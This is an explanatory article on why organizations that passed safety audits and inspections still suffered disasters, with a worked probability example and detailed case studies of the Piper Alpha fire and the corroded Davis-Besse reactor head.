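# Disasters at organizations that had passed safety audits and inspections

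## What does passing a safety audit mean?

A safety audit is a structured check of whether an organization's systems and records meet a stated standard. Oil companies, nuclear plants, food factories and aircraft makers all go through audits or similar reviews. Regulators, customers and insurers treat a good result as a reason to trust them, but that trust is sometimes misplaced. Outside reviewers had inspected, audited or certified the organizations behind the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of July 1988 (167 deaths), the corroded reactor head that workers found at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in March 2002 (no deaths), the Peanut Corporation of America salmonella outbreak of 2008 and 2009 (nine deaths), the Deepwater Horizon blowout of April 2010 (11 deaths) and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of October 2018 and March 2019 (346 deaths).

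A false pass is a favorable audit or inspection result for an organization or product that has a serious hazard. Understanding how false passes happen is useful now because frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, face calls for similar outside checks.

### Five kinds of check

People often use "audit" for any visit by an outsider with a checklist, but these visits differ considerably in what they cover and who conducts them.

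| Term | What it examines | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Equipment, premises or work, seen on a visit and compared with rules | Usually a government inspector, sometimes a customer's or the company's own staff |
| Audit | An organization's systems and records, compared with a stated standard | The company's own auditors, a customer, or a third-party auditor |
| Certification | Whatever the standard covers; the result is a formal statement that a product, site or organization meets it | An authorized body |
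| Delegated authority | Compliance with the regulator's rules | The company's own employees, on the regulator's behalf |
| Safety case | A documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use | The operator or its contractors write it; a regulator or independent reviewer may assess it |

A third-party auditor belongs to neither the audited organization nor its customer, although one of the two often pays for the audit. When auditors find a fault, they require a corrective action, which is a change the organization must make.

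Checking records can give a very different picture from inspecting the work itself. *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) describes a 2009 Australian government program that paid for insulation in private homes. In the first months, auditors inspected less than 1% of the installations. They gave priority to desktop audits, which check paperwork, because the aim was to detect fraud. Four installers died between October 2009 and February 2010, two of them by electrocution while fixing foil insulation with metal staples, and an auditor checking payment claims had little chance of foreseeing this.

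In one example of delegated authority, the reviewers of the safety assessment for the Boeing 787's electrical power system included Boeing's own "authorized representatives" as well as engineers from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator.

A safety case is in principle the most demanding of the five, because it gives the reviewer an argument to challenge, but in practice the author's frame of mind matters a lot. A team wrote a safety case for the British Nimrod aircraft shortly before one crashed in Afghanistan. The official review of the crash found that the team had started out believing the aircraft was safe, and suggested renaming such documents "risk cases".

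### Personal safety and process safety

Personal safety is protection against common hazards such as slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which mostly hurt one worker at a time. Companies usually measure it by injury rates. Process safety is protection against rare, large failures such as explosions and blowouts.

The standard example of confusing personal safety with process safety is BP's refinery at Texas City, where an explosion on March 23, 2005 killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), chaired by former Secretary of State James Baker, found that BP had significantly improved personal safety but had taken its falling injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable too. The panel noted that BP was not alone in doing this. Investigators at the U.S. Chemical Safety Board reached a similar view in *Full Board to Weigh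 Recommendations to OSHA, Oil Industry, BP, and Union* (2007). They found that managers tried to make the site safer between 2002 and 2005, but worked largely on slips, trips, falls and vehicle accidents while process safety continued to deteriorate.

A low injury rate is weak evidence that a site is safe from explosions, mainly because everyday injuries and explosions have few causes in common. Better boots and driving rules will lower the injury rate but won't fix a corroded pipe or a faulty gauge. On the day of the Texas City explosion, the liquid in a distillation tower reached 158 feet while a miscalibrated instrument showed it below nine feet and falling.

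Large failures are also too rare for counting them to be a good measure of a plant's safety. Suppose a plant has a 2% chance of a major explosion each year. Its chance of going ten years without one is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82%. So over a decade, this dangerous plant would probably have the same record as a safe one. The panel warned that time without a process accident may itself lead to complacency.

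A low injury rate is weak evidence that a company's equipment is safe. A high rate may still be cause for concern, because a company that cannot keep its walkways clear may not be testing its valves either.

### Three claims that people read into a pass

Take a relief valve, which opens to let pressure out of a vessel before the vessel bursts. An auditor who passes a plant's relief valves might have established any of the following:

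- The documents exist: there is a written test procedure, and there are signed test records.
- The plant follows the rules: the maintenance crew really does test the valves, on schedule and in the prescribed way.
- The thing is safe: the valves will open, and they are big enough for the worst release the plant could produce.

The people who live next to the plant care about the last of these. The auditor can most cheaply check the documents.

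Safety records can document work that nobody did. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board reported that supervisors at the Texas City refinery signed off equipment checks even though they knew the tower's level instrument had problems. The refinery's maintenance software also let staff close a work order without making any repair. An auditor reading those records would have seen completed checks and closed work orders.

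A company can also satisfy the rules, as its reviewers understand them, and still be dangerous. GS Yuasa, which made the lithium-ion batteries for the Boeing 787, drove a steel nail through one cell to cause a short circuit. From this single documented test, it concluded that a short circuit in one cell would not spread to its neighbors. The engineers used a development battery and did not run the test at the battery's maximum operating temperature, but reviewers at Boeing and the FAA accepted the analysis based on it. In January 2013, within the fleet's first 52,000 flight hours, two batteries on separate aircraft failed in the way the test had seemed to rule out. Rae and Alexander counted the words in the official investigation report on the first failure and found that "compliance" occurs 58 times and "risk" 18 times.

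The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel was concerned that BP's own process safety audits focused mainly on compliance and on whether legally required management systems were in place. BP did not appear to the panel to be using the audits to find out whether those systems kept its refineries safe.

Texas City, however, also shows that an audit can identify serious problems without getting them fixed. From 2002 onward, BP learned of such problems at the refinery from a series of audits and studies, and some of the findings reached executives in London. In 2003, external auditors reported infrastructure in poor condition and many overdue corrective actions. BP made some extra investments, which the Safety Board's chairman called "too little and too late".

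### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, 5 of every 100 plants are dangerous. Auditors inspect all of them, failing 20% of the dangerous plants and mistakenly failing 2% of the safe ones. A plant that passes has about a 4.1% chance of being dangerous, compared with 5% before the audit.

It is easiest to follow 1,000 plants, of which 50 are dangerous and 950 are safe.

1. Of the 50 dangerous plants, the auditors fail 10 (20%). The other 40 pass.
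2. Of the 950 safe plants, the auditors fail 19 (2%). The other 931 pass.
3. So 971 plants pass, and 40 of them are dangerous. 40 ÷ 971 is about 4.1%.

The chance that a given plant was dangerous was 5% before the audit and is about 4.1% after a pass, a drop of less than one percentage point.

If better auditors failed 90% of the dangerous plants and everything else stayed the same, only 5 dangerous plants would pass, along with the same 931 safe ones. About 0.5% of the plants that passed (5 ÷ 936) would be dangerous, so learning that a plant had passed would lower the chance that it was dangerous by roughly nine tenths.

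In general, if *d* is the share of plants that are dangerous, *c* the share of dangerous plants that the auditors catch, and *f* the share of safe plants that they fail by mistake, then

chance of danger after a pass = *d*(1 − *c*) ÷ [*d*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*)]

When *c* equals *f*, the auditors fail dangerous plants and safe ones at the same rate. The formula then gives *d*, so a pass provides no information about whether a plant is dangerous.

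The weak audit still has some use. Of the 29 plants it fails, 10 are dangerous, so a plant that fails has about a 34% chance of being dangerous, compared with 5% for all plants. A regulator would do well to follow up every fail. But weak auditors can also point to the real hazards they found and look quite effective, while four in five dangerous plants keep operating with a certificate.

Repeating the audit helps only a little. If each new team of weak auditors made its mistakes independently, passing a second audit would lower the chance that a plant is dangerous to about 3.4%, and passing a third would lower it to about 2.8%. But teams that check the same records against the same standard will tend to miss the same dangerous plants, in which case passing again adds almost no evidence of safety.

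The meaning of a pass depends on *c*, the share of dangerous plants that auditors catch. Estimating *c* requires studies of many audits, not just one disaster, and the people who rely on a certificate rarely know it. Suppose a plant's directors believe their auditors catch 90% of dangerous plants when the true figure is 20%. They will put the chance that their plant is dangerous at 0.5% when it is 4.1%, nearly eight times as high.

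### Probative blindness

Rae and Alexander call that gap "probative blindness". "Probative" means serving to test or prove something, and a safety activity shows probative blindness if it gives people "subjective confidence in safety disproportionate to the knowledge it provides about real problems".

GS Yuasa, which made the 787's batteries, put every one through a CT scanner to look for stray debris and for wrinkles in the cell windings, and it rejected fewer than 1% of them. After the battery failures, investigators found that the scanner's resolution settings were too coarse to show either defect. When they took apart batteries that had been in service, they found numerous defects. GS Yuasa could truthfully have told a customer that it scanned every battery, even though *c* in the worked example was close to zero for these faults.

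Safety work can be divided into three roles. Ensurance is making a system safer directly, for instance by adding a second shutdown mechanism. Assessment is finding out how safe the system is, and assurance is demonstrating to others that it is safe. Most audits and reviews combine assessment with assurance. A procedure that can demonstrate safety would often fail to reveal danger if there were any, though regulators tend to assume otherwise. Once everyone involved expects the demonstration to succeed and has planned the schedule around that, the assessment can go undone without anyone noticing.

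The formal test has three parts: someone carried out a specific activity, people intended or believed that it would provide new information about safety, and the organization's beliefs did not change as a result. The test leaves out whether those beliefs were wrong, because that can usually be judged only in hindsight. This makes it rather broad. Taken literally, it would include an excellent audit of a safe plant that changed nobody's mind. In their case studies, Rae and Alexander avoid this problem by counting only activities linked to a cause of the accident. They also exclude activities that raised awareness but led to no effective response, which seems to describe most of the Texas City audits.

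They suggest seven conditions that make blindness likely:

- a strong prior belief that the system is safe
- a drift from caring about safety to caring about compliance
- a definition of success as finding no problems
- a strong wish for certainty and closure
- too little skill or capacity for the analysis
- a separation between the safety staff and the people who design or run the system
- a situation in which any problem found would be hard to fix

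The first of these also suggests that several reviews aren't necessarily better than one. Thales, which designed the 787's battery subsystem, used GS Yuasa's figures, and Boeing's analysis used Thales's. The FAA then reviewed a battery that three companies had already found safe. All four reviews relied largely on a single nail-penetration test.

The evidence for the seven conditions is fairly thin. It comes from four accidents, chosen partly because beliefs about safety featured in accounts of them, with no comparison to organizations that had no accident. Rae and Alexander call their causal claims cautious hypotheses. The definition is better supported, because it needs only clear examples, and the CT scans are a very clear one.

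### Why audits spread anyway

*The Audit Explosion* (1994) gives an influential explanation of why so many organizations want to pass audits, even if a pass can mean so little. Its author, Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, was writing about Britain, where auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools, universities and environmental management. Governments were handing work to bodies they no longer ran directly, but they still had to show that someone was accountable for it. Audits let them do so, and also reassured people who were too far from the work to judge it themselves.

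Power argues that this shapes what auditors look at and helps explain why auditing survives its failures. Auditors cannot watch all the work, so they examine the organization's own systems for controlling it, and organizations respond by building systems that are easy to audit. After a scandal, people tend to blame the particular auditors and call for more or better audits, and are less likely to doubt auditing itself.

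Power's thesis is about why people want audits. He argued from the history of institutions, mostly in finance and public services, and did not measure how often auditors miss a danger. Accountability can also improve safety in a way that the worked example leaves out, since a manager who knows that the auditors are coming may get the relief valves tested beforehand. Taking comfort in a pass is reasonable when the auditors catch 90% of dangerous plants. But a certificate does not normally state the catch rate, so a distant buyer can't tell a pass that leaves a 4.1% chance of danger from one that leaves a 0.5% chance. A company that needs the certificate only to satisfy that buyer has little reason to pay for the better audit.

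## What did inspectors miss on Piper Alpha before the 1988 fire?

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, about 120 miles northeast of Aberdeen. On July 6, 1988, explosions and fires destroyed it and killed 167 people. Inspectors from the UK Department of Energy, which regulated offshore safety, had visited in June 1987 and June 1988. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that the inspectors had missed faults that were easy to find. For example, the crew routinely broke the rules for handing over unfinished maintenance, and scale had blocked many of the sprinklers.

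### The accident

Some of the gas Piper Alpha produced condensed into a flammable liquid, mostly propane, called condensate. Two pumps, A and B, pushed the condensate into the oil pipeline to shore, one running while the other was on standby.

According to the inquiry's reconstruction of the evening, described in Macleod and Richardson's *Piper Alpha*, Pump A was out of service for maintenance that had not yet begun. As a separate job, a crew had removed the pump's relief valve and closed off the open pipe with a blind flange, a metal plate bolted over the end. When the valve was ready to go back, the fitter could not get the lifting equipment he needed, so he left the job until the next day (Loss Prevention Bulletin, 2018).

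At about 9:45 p.m., pump B stopped and would not restart. The night shift knew pump A was awaiting maintenance but did not know its relief valve was missing. Cullen concluded that they most likely started pump A, and that condensate leaked past the flange, which nobody had fully tightened or tested for leaks. As little as 30 kilograms of condensate may have escaped before it exploded at about 10 p.m.

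The explosion cut the main power, wrecked the control room and broke an oil line, which fed a large fire. Gas pipelines connected Piper Alpha to other platforms, and at about 10:20 the first of these burst, releasing roughly three tonnes of gas a second. Two more burst over the next hour. Of the 226 people on board, 61 survived. Many of the others had waited in the accommodation block for an evacuation that never came. Two rescuers also died.

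Cullen's account of the first leak is the most likely explanation but is unproven, because most of the wreckage stayed on the seabed and key witnesses had died. His findings about how Occidental, the company that ran the platform, managed safety are better supported because they rest largely on testimony about ordinary working practice. Most of them would hold even if the leak had started somewhere else.

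### The permit-to-work system

A permit to work is a signed form that authorizes one maintenance job. Platforms use permits to keep one job from making another dangerous. Staff issue them from a central point, and a pump should not go back into use until the people who worked on it and the people who operate it have both signed that it is ready.

On Piper Alpha, pump A and its relief valve had separate permits, and neither mentioned the other. Staff kept suspended permits in the safety office rather than the control room, and filed them by trade rather than location. An operator looking for permits on pump A could easily have missed the one for its valve. Looking at the pump would not have shown that the valve was missing, because the valve's place was about eight meters above it and 15 meters away. The crew also did not lock the isolation valves on equipment under maintenance, which would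 have stopped anyone from starting the pump by mistake.

Occidental's written procedure required maintenance and operations staff to inspect the site and sign the permit together at the end of the day shift. But the operators were busy with their own shift change then, and maintenance supervisors had got used to signing permits and leaving them on a desk. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), a summary of Cullen's report, describes much the same thing happening on July 6. The supervisor returned the valve permit to the control room without telling the operators that the job was unfinished. The outgoing shift then told the incoming one about the pump but not about the valve, which nobody had mentioned in the logs either.

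An inspector could have checked for many of the permit breaches on a normal visit. Permits were often missing signatures and gas test results, so reading a handful would probably have revealed a problem. Operators also often signed off jobs without going to look at them, which was harder to see on paper. To catch that, an inspector would have had to watch a shift change or ask people how they really signed off jobs. One survivor told a National Academies workshop that he sometimes found nobody in the control room to sign his permit, and would go for coffee until an operator came back.

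The same survivor recalled that Occidental typically shut the platform down for three to six weeks in summer to test its relief valves. In 1988 the platform kept producing during the work, so it was unusually important for the night shift to know which valves were missing.

The Department of Energy also had a specific reason to look at permits during the June 1988 inspection. Nine months earlier, in September 1987, a rigger had died on Piper Alpha after the night shift improvised a lifting job without the additional permit it needed and without information that the day shift should have passed on. John Wakeham, the energy secretary, later told Parliament that the permit system had broken down in that accident too, and that Occidental was fined after his Department investigated (Hansard, 1990).

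Occidental held its own inquiry into the death, but did not examine the quality of the handover between the maintenance supervisors. In a speech for the 30th anniversary of the disaster, Cullen said the company's actions after the death had no lasting effect on practice. He said the permit system was "being operated routinely in a casual and unsafe manner".

Occidental's managers thought the permit system was working because nobody had told them otherwise. The lead safety operator monitored it and reported no problems, and management never reviewed it independently. A lack of complaints is evidence of safety only if people would have reported problems and managers would have listened. A senior maintenance technician raised concerns about permits at a company headquarters meeting earlier in 1988, but the system did not substantially improve.

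### Who had checked the platform

Three outside organizations had checked Piper Alpha in about the six months before the fire, and Occidental was supposed to do its own checks. A written answer in Hansard (1988), the official record of the UK Parliament, gives the dates of two of the outside surveys.

| Who checked | What they examined | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy | A sample of conditions, to judge the safety of the whole platform | June 1987 and June 1988 | Missed "readily ascertainable" faults, according to Cullen |
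| Lloyd's Register of Shipping | Structural fire safety, as part of the annual survey for the platform's certificate of fitness | January to April 1988 | The platform kept operating |
| Department of Transport | Fire-fighting equipment | Completed February 1988 | Satisfactory |
| Occidental | Fire protection, in a 1983 audit; the permit system, through its lead safety operator | 1983 and continuously | The audit advised a change to the fire pumps; the safety operator reported no problems with permits |

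Lloyd's Register was the platform's certifying authority, an outside body that surveyed it for the government. Certifying authorities reported to the energy secretary but, according to another answer in Hansard (1988), did not have to copy their reports to any other organization. So the Department of Transport's surveyors, for instance, had no guarantee of seeing what Lloyd's Register had found about the structure their fire-fighting equipment was supposed to protect.

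The Department of Transport's satisfactory report after its February 1988 survey appears to have been wrong. In May, tests showed that around half of the sprinkler heads were blocked in the module where the fires would later be most severe, and it is unlikely that all the blockages had formed since the survey. Occidental had known about blocked heads since 1984 and had started to replace the corroded pipes that supplied them, but the work was behind schedule. The surveyors would probably have found the problem if they had run water through the system. The Department of Energy's inspector could have found it more easily in June by asking for the May test results.

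The largest hazard was the gas in the pipelines. If a pipeline burst near a fire, the crew would have had no way to stop the gas already in it from feeding the flames, because there were no isolation valves on the seabed. Consultants told Occidental in 1986 that a prolonged high-pressure gas fire would be almost impossible to fight and that the pipelines would take hours to depressurize. A member of the company's loss prevention department warned in 1987 of the danger to the people on board. Early in 1988, the facilities engineering manager reported that the structure could fail within 10 to 15 minutes if a large store of oil or gas fed the fire.

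Managers rejected seabed valves and fireproofing for the steel as impractical. They relied instead on emergency shutdown valves and a limited sprinkler system, and the first explosion disabled both. Cullen objected that the managers had based their judgment on qualitative opinion, without systematically assessing what could happen.

It is less clear who outside Occidental was responsible for challenging that decision. Lloyd's Register was surveying structural fire safety in the same few months as the engineering manager's warning, but the steel had no fireproofing when the platform burned. Offshore rules at the time mostly prescribed particular solutions. Macleod and Richardson argue that nobody deals with the practices such rules leave out. An inspector could therefore confirm that each required item was present without asking whether the platform would survive a gas fire. Cullen wanted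 operators to answer that question in a safety case, which the regulator would review.

### Cullen's verdict on the inspections

Department of Energy inspectors worked by sampling: they looked at parts of a platform and drew conclusions about the rest. Cullen allowed for this but still found the 1987 and 1988 inspections "superficial to the point of being of little use as a test of safety" (quoted in Los Angeles Times, 1990). Vielvoye (1990) reports that Cullen saw a "striking contrast" between what the inspectors had found and what witnesses told the inquiry.

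Inspectors who check only a sample can more easily be excused for missing a rare fault than a common one. If an inspector had picked five sprinkler heads at random in the worst module, where about half were blocked, the chance that all five would be clear was one half to the fifth power, or about 3%. If only 1% had been blocked, the chance would have been about 95%, and nobody could reasonably blame the inspector for passing them.

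Occidental was supposed to hold evacuation drills every week, but the records for one six-month period listed only 13, about half the required number. An inspector could have found this by counting the drills recorded. Occidental had also not held a full-scale shutdown drill in the three years before the disaster.

Cullen gave two reasons for the poor inspections that were not the individual inspectors' fault. The Department was persistently short of staff and gave them inadequate guidance. Frank Dobson, the opposition's energy spokesman, told Parliament that at the time of the disaster the Department had eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations, and that nine of the 46 posts in its safety section were vacant. A minister had said in Hansard (1988) that the Department carried out more than 200 inspections a year. If Dobson's figure is right, each field inspector had to make about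 25 offshore visits a year, besides writing them up and investigating accidents.

Wakeham answered that the number of inspectors had doubled to 60 since 1980, and that the certifying authorities contributed the equivalent of another 450 full-time staff. These figures don't really contradict Dobson's, since Wakeham was describing 1990 and appears to have counted more than field staff. The certifying authorities' work was also little help with permits if their surveyors mainly looked at steel and equipment.

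More inspectors might not have solved the problem. Cullen questioned "in a fundamental sense" whether this type of inspection could assess how well an operator managed safety. An inspector who finds a corroded pipe can have it replaced, but won't know why the company let it corrode or which other pipes it is neglecting. To learn that, the inspector would need to examine how the company finds and fixes faults, then check with the crew that the process works as the managers describe.

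Wakeham gave Parliament a milder reading, saying that Cullen had not questioned the effectiveness of the inspection system "in its own terms" and that the inspections had revealed a number of deficiencies, some of which led to a successful prosecution. The first claim is hard to reconcile with Cullen's remark about superficiality. The only prosecution Wakeham described followed the rigger's death, so the Department seems to have built that case by investigating a fatal accident rather than through a routine inspection.

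The Department could not always say how much work an inspection had involved. Its inspectors had also visited on February 21, 1984, about a month before an earlier explosion in the gas compression module, where the 1988 disaster began. When Dobson asked how many hours the visit had taken, Wakeham replied in Hansard (1990) that the information was not available. The inspection may have been thorough, but it is difficult for an outsider to tell without knowing even how long it took.

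### The fire pumps: a fault that an audit did find

Piper Alpha's fire pumps could start automatically when a fire broke out. But they drew in seawater through intakes under the platform, and a diver within about five meters could be pulled toward an intake when a pump started. This had happened to one diver a few years before the disaster, and the diver survived. Occidental's crew therefore switched the pumps to manual whenever divers were in the water. Because diving was frequent, the pumps were on manual most of the time.

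A fire protection audit in 1983 recommended ending this practice. Other platforms protected divers by staying in close contact with them, and switched off the automatic start only when someone was working near an intake. Piper Alpha's practice was more cautious toward divers than Occidental's own policies required. Yet it continued for another five years, and Cullen's report criticized the company for it.

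This protected personal safety at the expense of process safety. A colleague being sucked into a pipe is much easier to picture than a fire that kills most of the crew. The auditors in 1983 had noticed the right problem and proposed a practical solution, so a better audit would have made little difference. Piper Alpha lacked someone with the authority to make the change and a reason to check that it had happened.

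On the night of the fire, the pumps were set to manual. Men tried to reach them and start them, but smoke and flames drove them back, and the platform's own system put no water on the fire. It is uncertain how much automatic pumps would have helped, because the explosion may have broken the water main and many of the sprinkler heads were blocked. Water could not have put out the oil fires, but Macleod and Richardson think it might have cooled the gas pipelines enough to prevent, or at least significantly delay, the first rupture.

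## Why was Davis-Besse allowed to run with a corroding reactor head?

In early March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant on Lake Erie in Ohio, found that acid had eaten a pineapple-sized hole through the reactor's steel lid. It was a near miss, and nobody was hurt. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had two inspectors based at the site and had given the plant its best rating for almost two years. Signs of a leak had appeared since 1998, but the company and the NRC attributed each one to a harmless cause. In late 2001 the NRC drafted an order to shut the plant for an inspection, then let it run for another seven weeks.

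### How the acid got through

The reactor's cooling water is under very high pressure, about 2,150 pounds per square inch. It contains boric acid because boron absorbs neutrons, which helps operators control the nuclear reaction. The reactor's lid, called the reactor head, was made of carbon steel and weighed 80 tons. It was 18 feet across and more than six inches thick. Sixty-nine vertical tubes, called nozzles, passed through it, most of them for control rods. The nozzles were made of an alloy that resists corrosion but can crack, while the head's carbon steel corrodes quickly in liquid boric acid.

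A long crack opened in nozzle 3. Engineers expected leaking water to flash into steam on the hot head and leave dry crystals, which do little harm to steel. But some of the water evidently stayed liquid under the crust of crystals, grew more acidic as it evaporated, and ate into the metal. Tests had shown that this could remove up to four inches of steel a year. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FirstEnergy), later estimated the leak at 0.025 gallons a minute, or about 36 gallons a day.

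Workers found the hole partly by luck. They had shut the reactor down to refuel it and to look for cracked nozzles. While they were repairing nozzle 3, the nozzle tipped to one side. More than six inches of steel should have held it upright. At the bottom of the hole, only the head's stainless steel lining remained. The lining was about three-sixteenths of an inch thick and was meant to prevent corrosion, not to hold pressure. It had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking.

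If the lining had burst, the cooling water would have escaped. Backup systems should then have kept the core cool. If they had failed too, the core would probably have melted and released radioactive material, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review by the agency that audits the federal government for Congress. In May 2004, the NRC made a preliminary estimate that the plant could have run for another 2 to 13 months before the head failed, but cautioned that this was very uncertain. FirstEnergy had originally asked to keep the plant running until March 31, 2002, about two weeks before the earliest date in that range.

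### The signs that people explained away

The NRC allowed plants up to one gallon a minute of "unidentified" leakage, water that staff could not trace. It allowed no leakage through the walls of the cooling system, which include the nozzles. Unidentified leakage at Davis-Besse was 0.06 gallons a minute or less until mid-1998, then rose to as much as 0.8. Most of this came from a relief valve. After FirstEnergy fixed the valve in May 1999, the rate settled at 0.15 to 0.25 gallons, still several times the old level. The NRC did not pursue the difference because the rate was well under the limit.

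Staff calculated leakage by comparing water levels, and the result varied so much from day to day that it was sometimes negative. The nozzle leak would have been hard to spot from these numbers alone, but the acid also left visible traces around the plant.

The first warning signs were in the radiation monitors, which sampled the air inside the containment building partly to detect leaks. Staff normally changed the monitors' filters once a month, but from late 1998 boric acid clogged them so quickly that staff had to change them every week or two, and sometimes every day. In May 1999 the filters also began to collect a reddish-brown dust. A laboratory identified it as iron oxide, or rust, and thought it had probably come from a very small steam leak.

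A task force of NRC staff later investigated how the agency and the company had missed the corrosion. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* describes what FirstEnergy did about the clogged filters. The company moved the sampling points to places where the filters clogged less often, put extra air filters in the building, and asked the NRC to relax a rule that could force a shutdown when monitors were out of service. The NRC agreed to relax the rule in November 1999. None of these steps addressed the leak. The NRC's resident inspectors, who worked at the plant, wrote about the clogging and the rust in their reports for the summer and fall of 1999. They credited the company with trying hard to find the cause and called the problem a "distraction to plant personnel".

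The containment air coolers had similar trouble. Before 1998 they seldom needed cleaning, but staff cleaned boric acid off them 28 times between November 1998 and May 2001. When the plant shut down in February 2002, staff removed 15 more five-gallon buckets of the acid. The engineer in charge told the task force that he would start the paperwork for the next cleaning as soon as a crew finished one.

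FirstEnergy mostly blamed the relief valve. This was a poor explanation, since the valve released steam from a part of the system where the boron concentration was much lower, and 11 of the 28 cleanings took place after the company had fixed the valve. The plant's staff had seen the same thing in 1992, when a connection leaked on a pipe that vented the reactor head and boric acid coated the coolers. The company left that leak unrepaired for about a year, and the acid ate away more than an inch of metal.

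Many people at the NRC knew about the filters and coolers. The branch chief who supervised the resident inspectors recorded both in his daily logbook for about three years, and said he normally raised such issues at the regional office's morning meeting. When he visited the plant, he asked about the leakage, and the company gave him plausible answers. Most of his senior managers did not remember hearing about it. Another branch chief, whose staff oversaw the inspection of the reactor head in 2000, told the NRC's Inspector General that he had not known about the problem.

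The clearest sign appeared on the head itself during the refueling shutdown of April 2000, when plant staff found red, lava-like boric acid coming out of the inspection openings around the base of the structure above it. A FirstEnergy official said he showed one of the resident inspectors a report with photographs of rust-colored acid on the head. The inspector told GAO that he did not remember the report but had no reason to doubt the official. He said the photographs would not have worried him, because he did not know what rust and boric acid might mean and assumed the company would deal with the head before restarting. The second resident inspector thought he might well have read the report, and said he too would have relied on the company's plan to clean the head. The task force found that the senior resident inspector had known about the deposits but did not tell his supervisor or follow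 up.

The color of the deposits should have revealed the corrosion. Dry boric acid is white, and red or brown deposits are a sign that steel is corroding. The NRC was largely to blame for the inspectors not knowing this. The regional inspector who oversaw the work on the head in 2000 did not know about the agency's bulletins and letters on boric acid, although the NRC issued only about six a year on all subjects.

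The plant's engineers had less excuse for missing the corrosion. In 1998, leaking acid had completely dissolved one nut on a large valve at Davis-Besse and 93% of another. The company then trained some staff to recognize corrosion, with a test that included a question on red and brown deposits. In May 2001, a Davis-Besse engineer presented the lessons of the valve damage at an industry workshop. His last slide read "May your boric acid always be white!" NRC inspectors later concluded that the corrosion of the head had gone undetected for at least four years, so it was probably well under way when he gave the talk.

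### A cleaning program that existed on paper

Davis-Besse adopted a written procedure for controlling boric acid in 1989, after the NRC asked plants of its type to have one. The NRC visited in 1990 and found the program acceptable. After the valve damage, the NRC cited the company for a violation, reviewed its completed and planned improvements, and judged them adequate. GAO found that the NRC never checked whether the planned improvements were made. In 2000 the NRC dropped its procedure for inspecting boric acid programs because inspectors had rarely had time to use it.

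The plant's procedure required staff to remove boric acid from the reactor head and check the steel for corrosion, but they could reach the head only through 18 openings, each five inches by seven, which people at the plant called "mouse-holes". They pushed a camera through the holes, and then a putty knife and a vacuum cleaner on poles. In 1996 an engineer reported that they could inspect only 50% to 60% of the head, and that acid remained in the middle. His report stayed open for nearly three years, and staff closed it partly because they assumed dry acid would not harm the steel.

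Engineers at the plant had proposed bigger openings in 1990, which would have made the job much easier. FirstEnergy canceled the project in 1992, revived it in 1994 and then postponed it at least 11 times, mainly because of the cost.

By April 2000, the people filming the reactor head were talking about "mountains" of boron, and their camera got stuck in it. An engineer began the required checklist and recommended a detailed inspection, but nobody completed the form. A crew washed the head with hot, high-pressure water. After the first day, someone removed the cleaning equipment without consulting the engineer leading the job, and the crew moved the head back to the reactor that same day, as scheduled. The work order recorded that the job was done "without deviations", although a videotape made after the wash shows boric acid still on the middle of the head.

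FirstEnergy's own quality auditors then praised the work, listing "aggressive cleaning" of the head as a strength and complimenting the engineers on their "noteworthy persistence". The auditors told the NRC task force that they had relied on the written report of the problem. They had not looked at the head, watched the cleaning or seen the videotapes. Watching the tape of the washed head would have taken little effort and shown them that their conclusion was wrong.

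The people responsible for the program were also overstretched. Engineering staff fell from 218 in 1991 to 123 in 2001, and the engineering budget fell by almost 60% after inflation. The engineer who coordinated the boric acid program was also responsible for several of the plant's cooling and pumping systems. One manager told the task force that the schedule was a factor in the decision not to clean the head completely.

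### Two years of green ratings

In April 2000 the NRC began grading plants by color. Green meant acceptable performance with very little effect on safety, and white, yellow and red meant increasingly serious problems. Davis-Besse received only green grades until workers found the hole. Under the previous system, the NRC had consistently considered the plant a good performer.

The grades combined the NRC's inspection findings with figures that companies reported about themselves, including leakage. The leak from nozzle 3 was one fortieth of the one-gallon limit, so the leakage test had almost no chance of catching this fault, and Davis-Besse could pass it while acid ate through the head.

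Inspectors might have made up for this by reporting the clogged filters and dirty coolers. But the new system restricted inspection reports to issues that the NRC considered more than minor, and leakage below the limit did not qualify. After the change, the reports no longer mentioned the filters or coolers.

A good rating also led to fewer inspection hours, and so to fewer chances to find anything that would lower the rating. The regional office spent less time discussing plants that it thought were doing well, and sent its people to the ones that were struggling. The region had no senior project engineer for Davis-Besse from September 1999 until May 2000, a period that included the refueling shutdown when staff photographed the rust. Still, GAO doubted that filling the vacancies would have been enough, because the inspectors might not have followed up on signs that they did not understand.

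### The decision to keep running

In spring 2001, inspectors at the Oconee nuclear plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around several nozzles. Such cracks are more dangerous than lengthwise ones because the nozzle can snap off and shoot out of the head. In August the NRC sent the operators of similar reactors a bulletin asking them to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or explain why it was safe to wait. Twelve US reactors, including Davis-Besse, either had cracks already or were highly likely to develop them. The operators of ten agreed to inspect by the deadline. The operator of an eleventh, at the D.C. Cook plant in Michigan, asked to wait until mid-January, and the NRC agreed because the reactor had been shut down for about a month that fall.

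FirstEnergy wanted to wait until it refueled Davis-Besse, after March 31, 2002. It told the NRC that the reactor met the rules and would continue to do so.

There was good reason to doubt this. The same manufacturer had built six other reactors, and all six had cracked, leaking nozzles. One of FirstEnergy's managers agreed that Davis-Besse probably had cracks and leaks too. In September, NRC staff tested the company's proposal against five safety principles and concluded that it met only one, then later decided that it probably met none.

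A leaking nozzle would have been a clear violation, and the NRC could have closed the plant for it. But officials believed they needed direct proof of a leak, and the only way to get it was to shut the reactor down and look. GAO called this a Catch-22. In its 28-year history, the NRC had ordered an operating plant to shut down only once, in 1987, after finding control room staff asleep.

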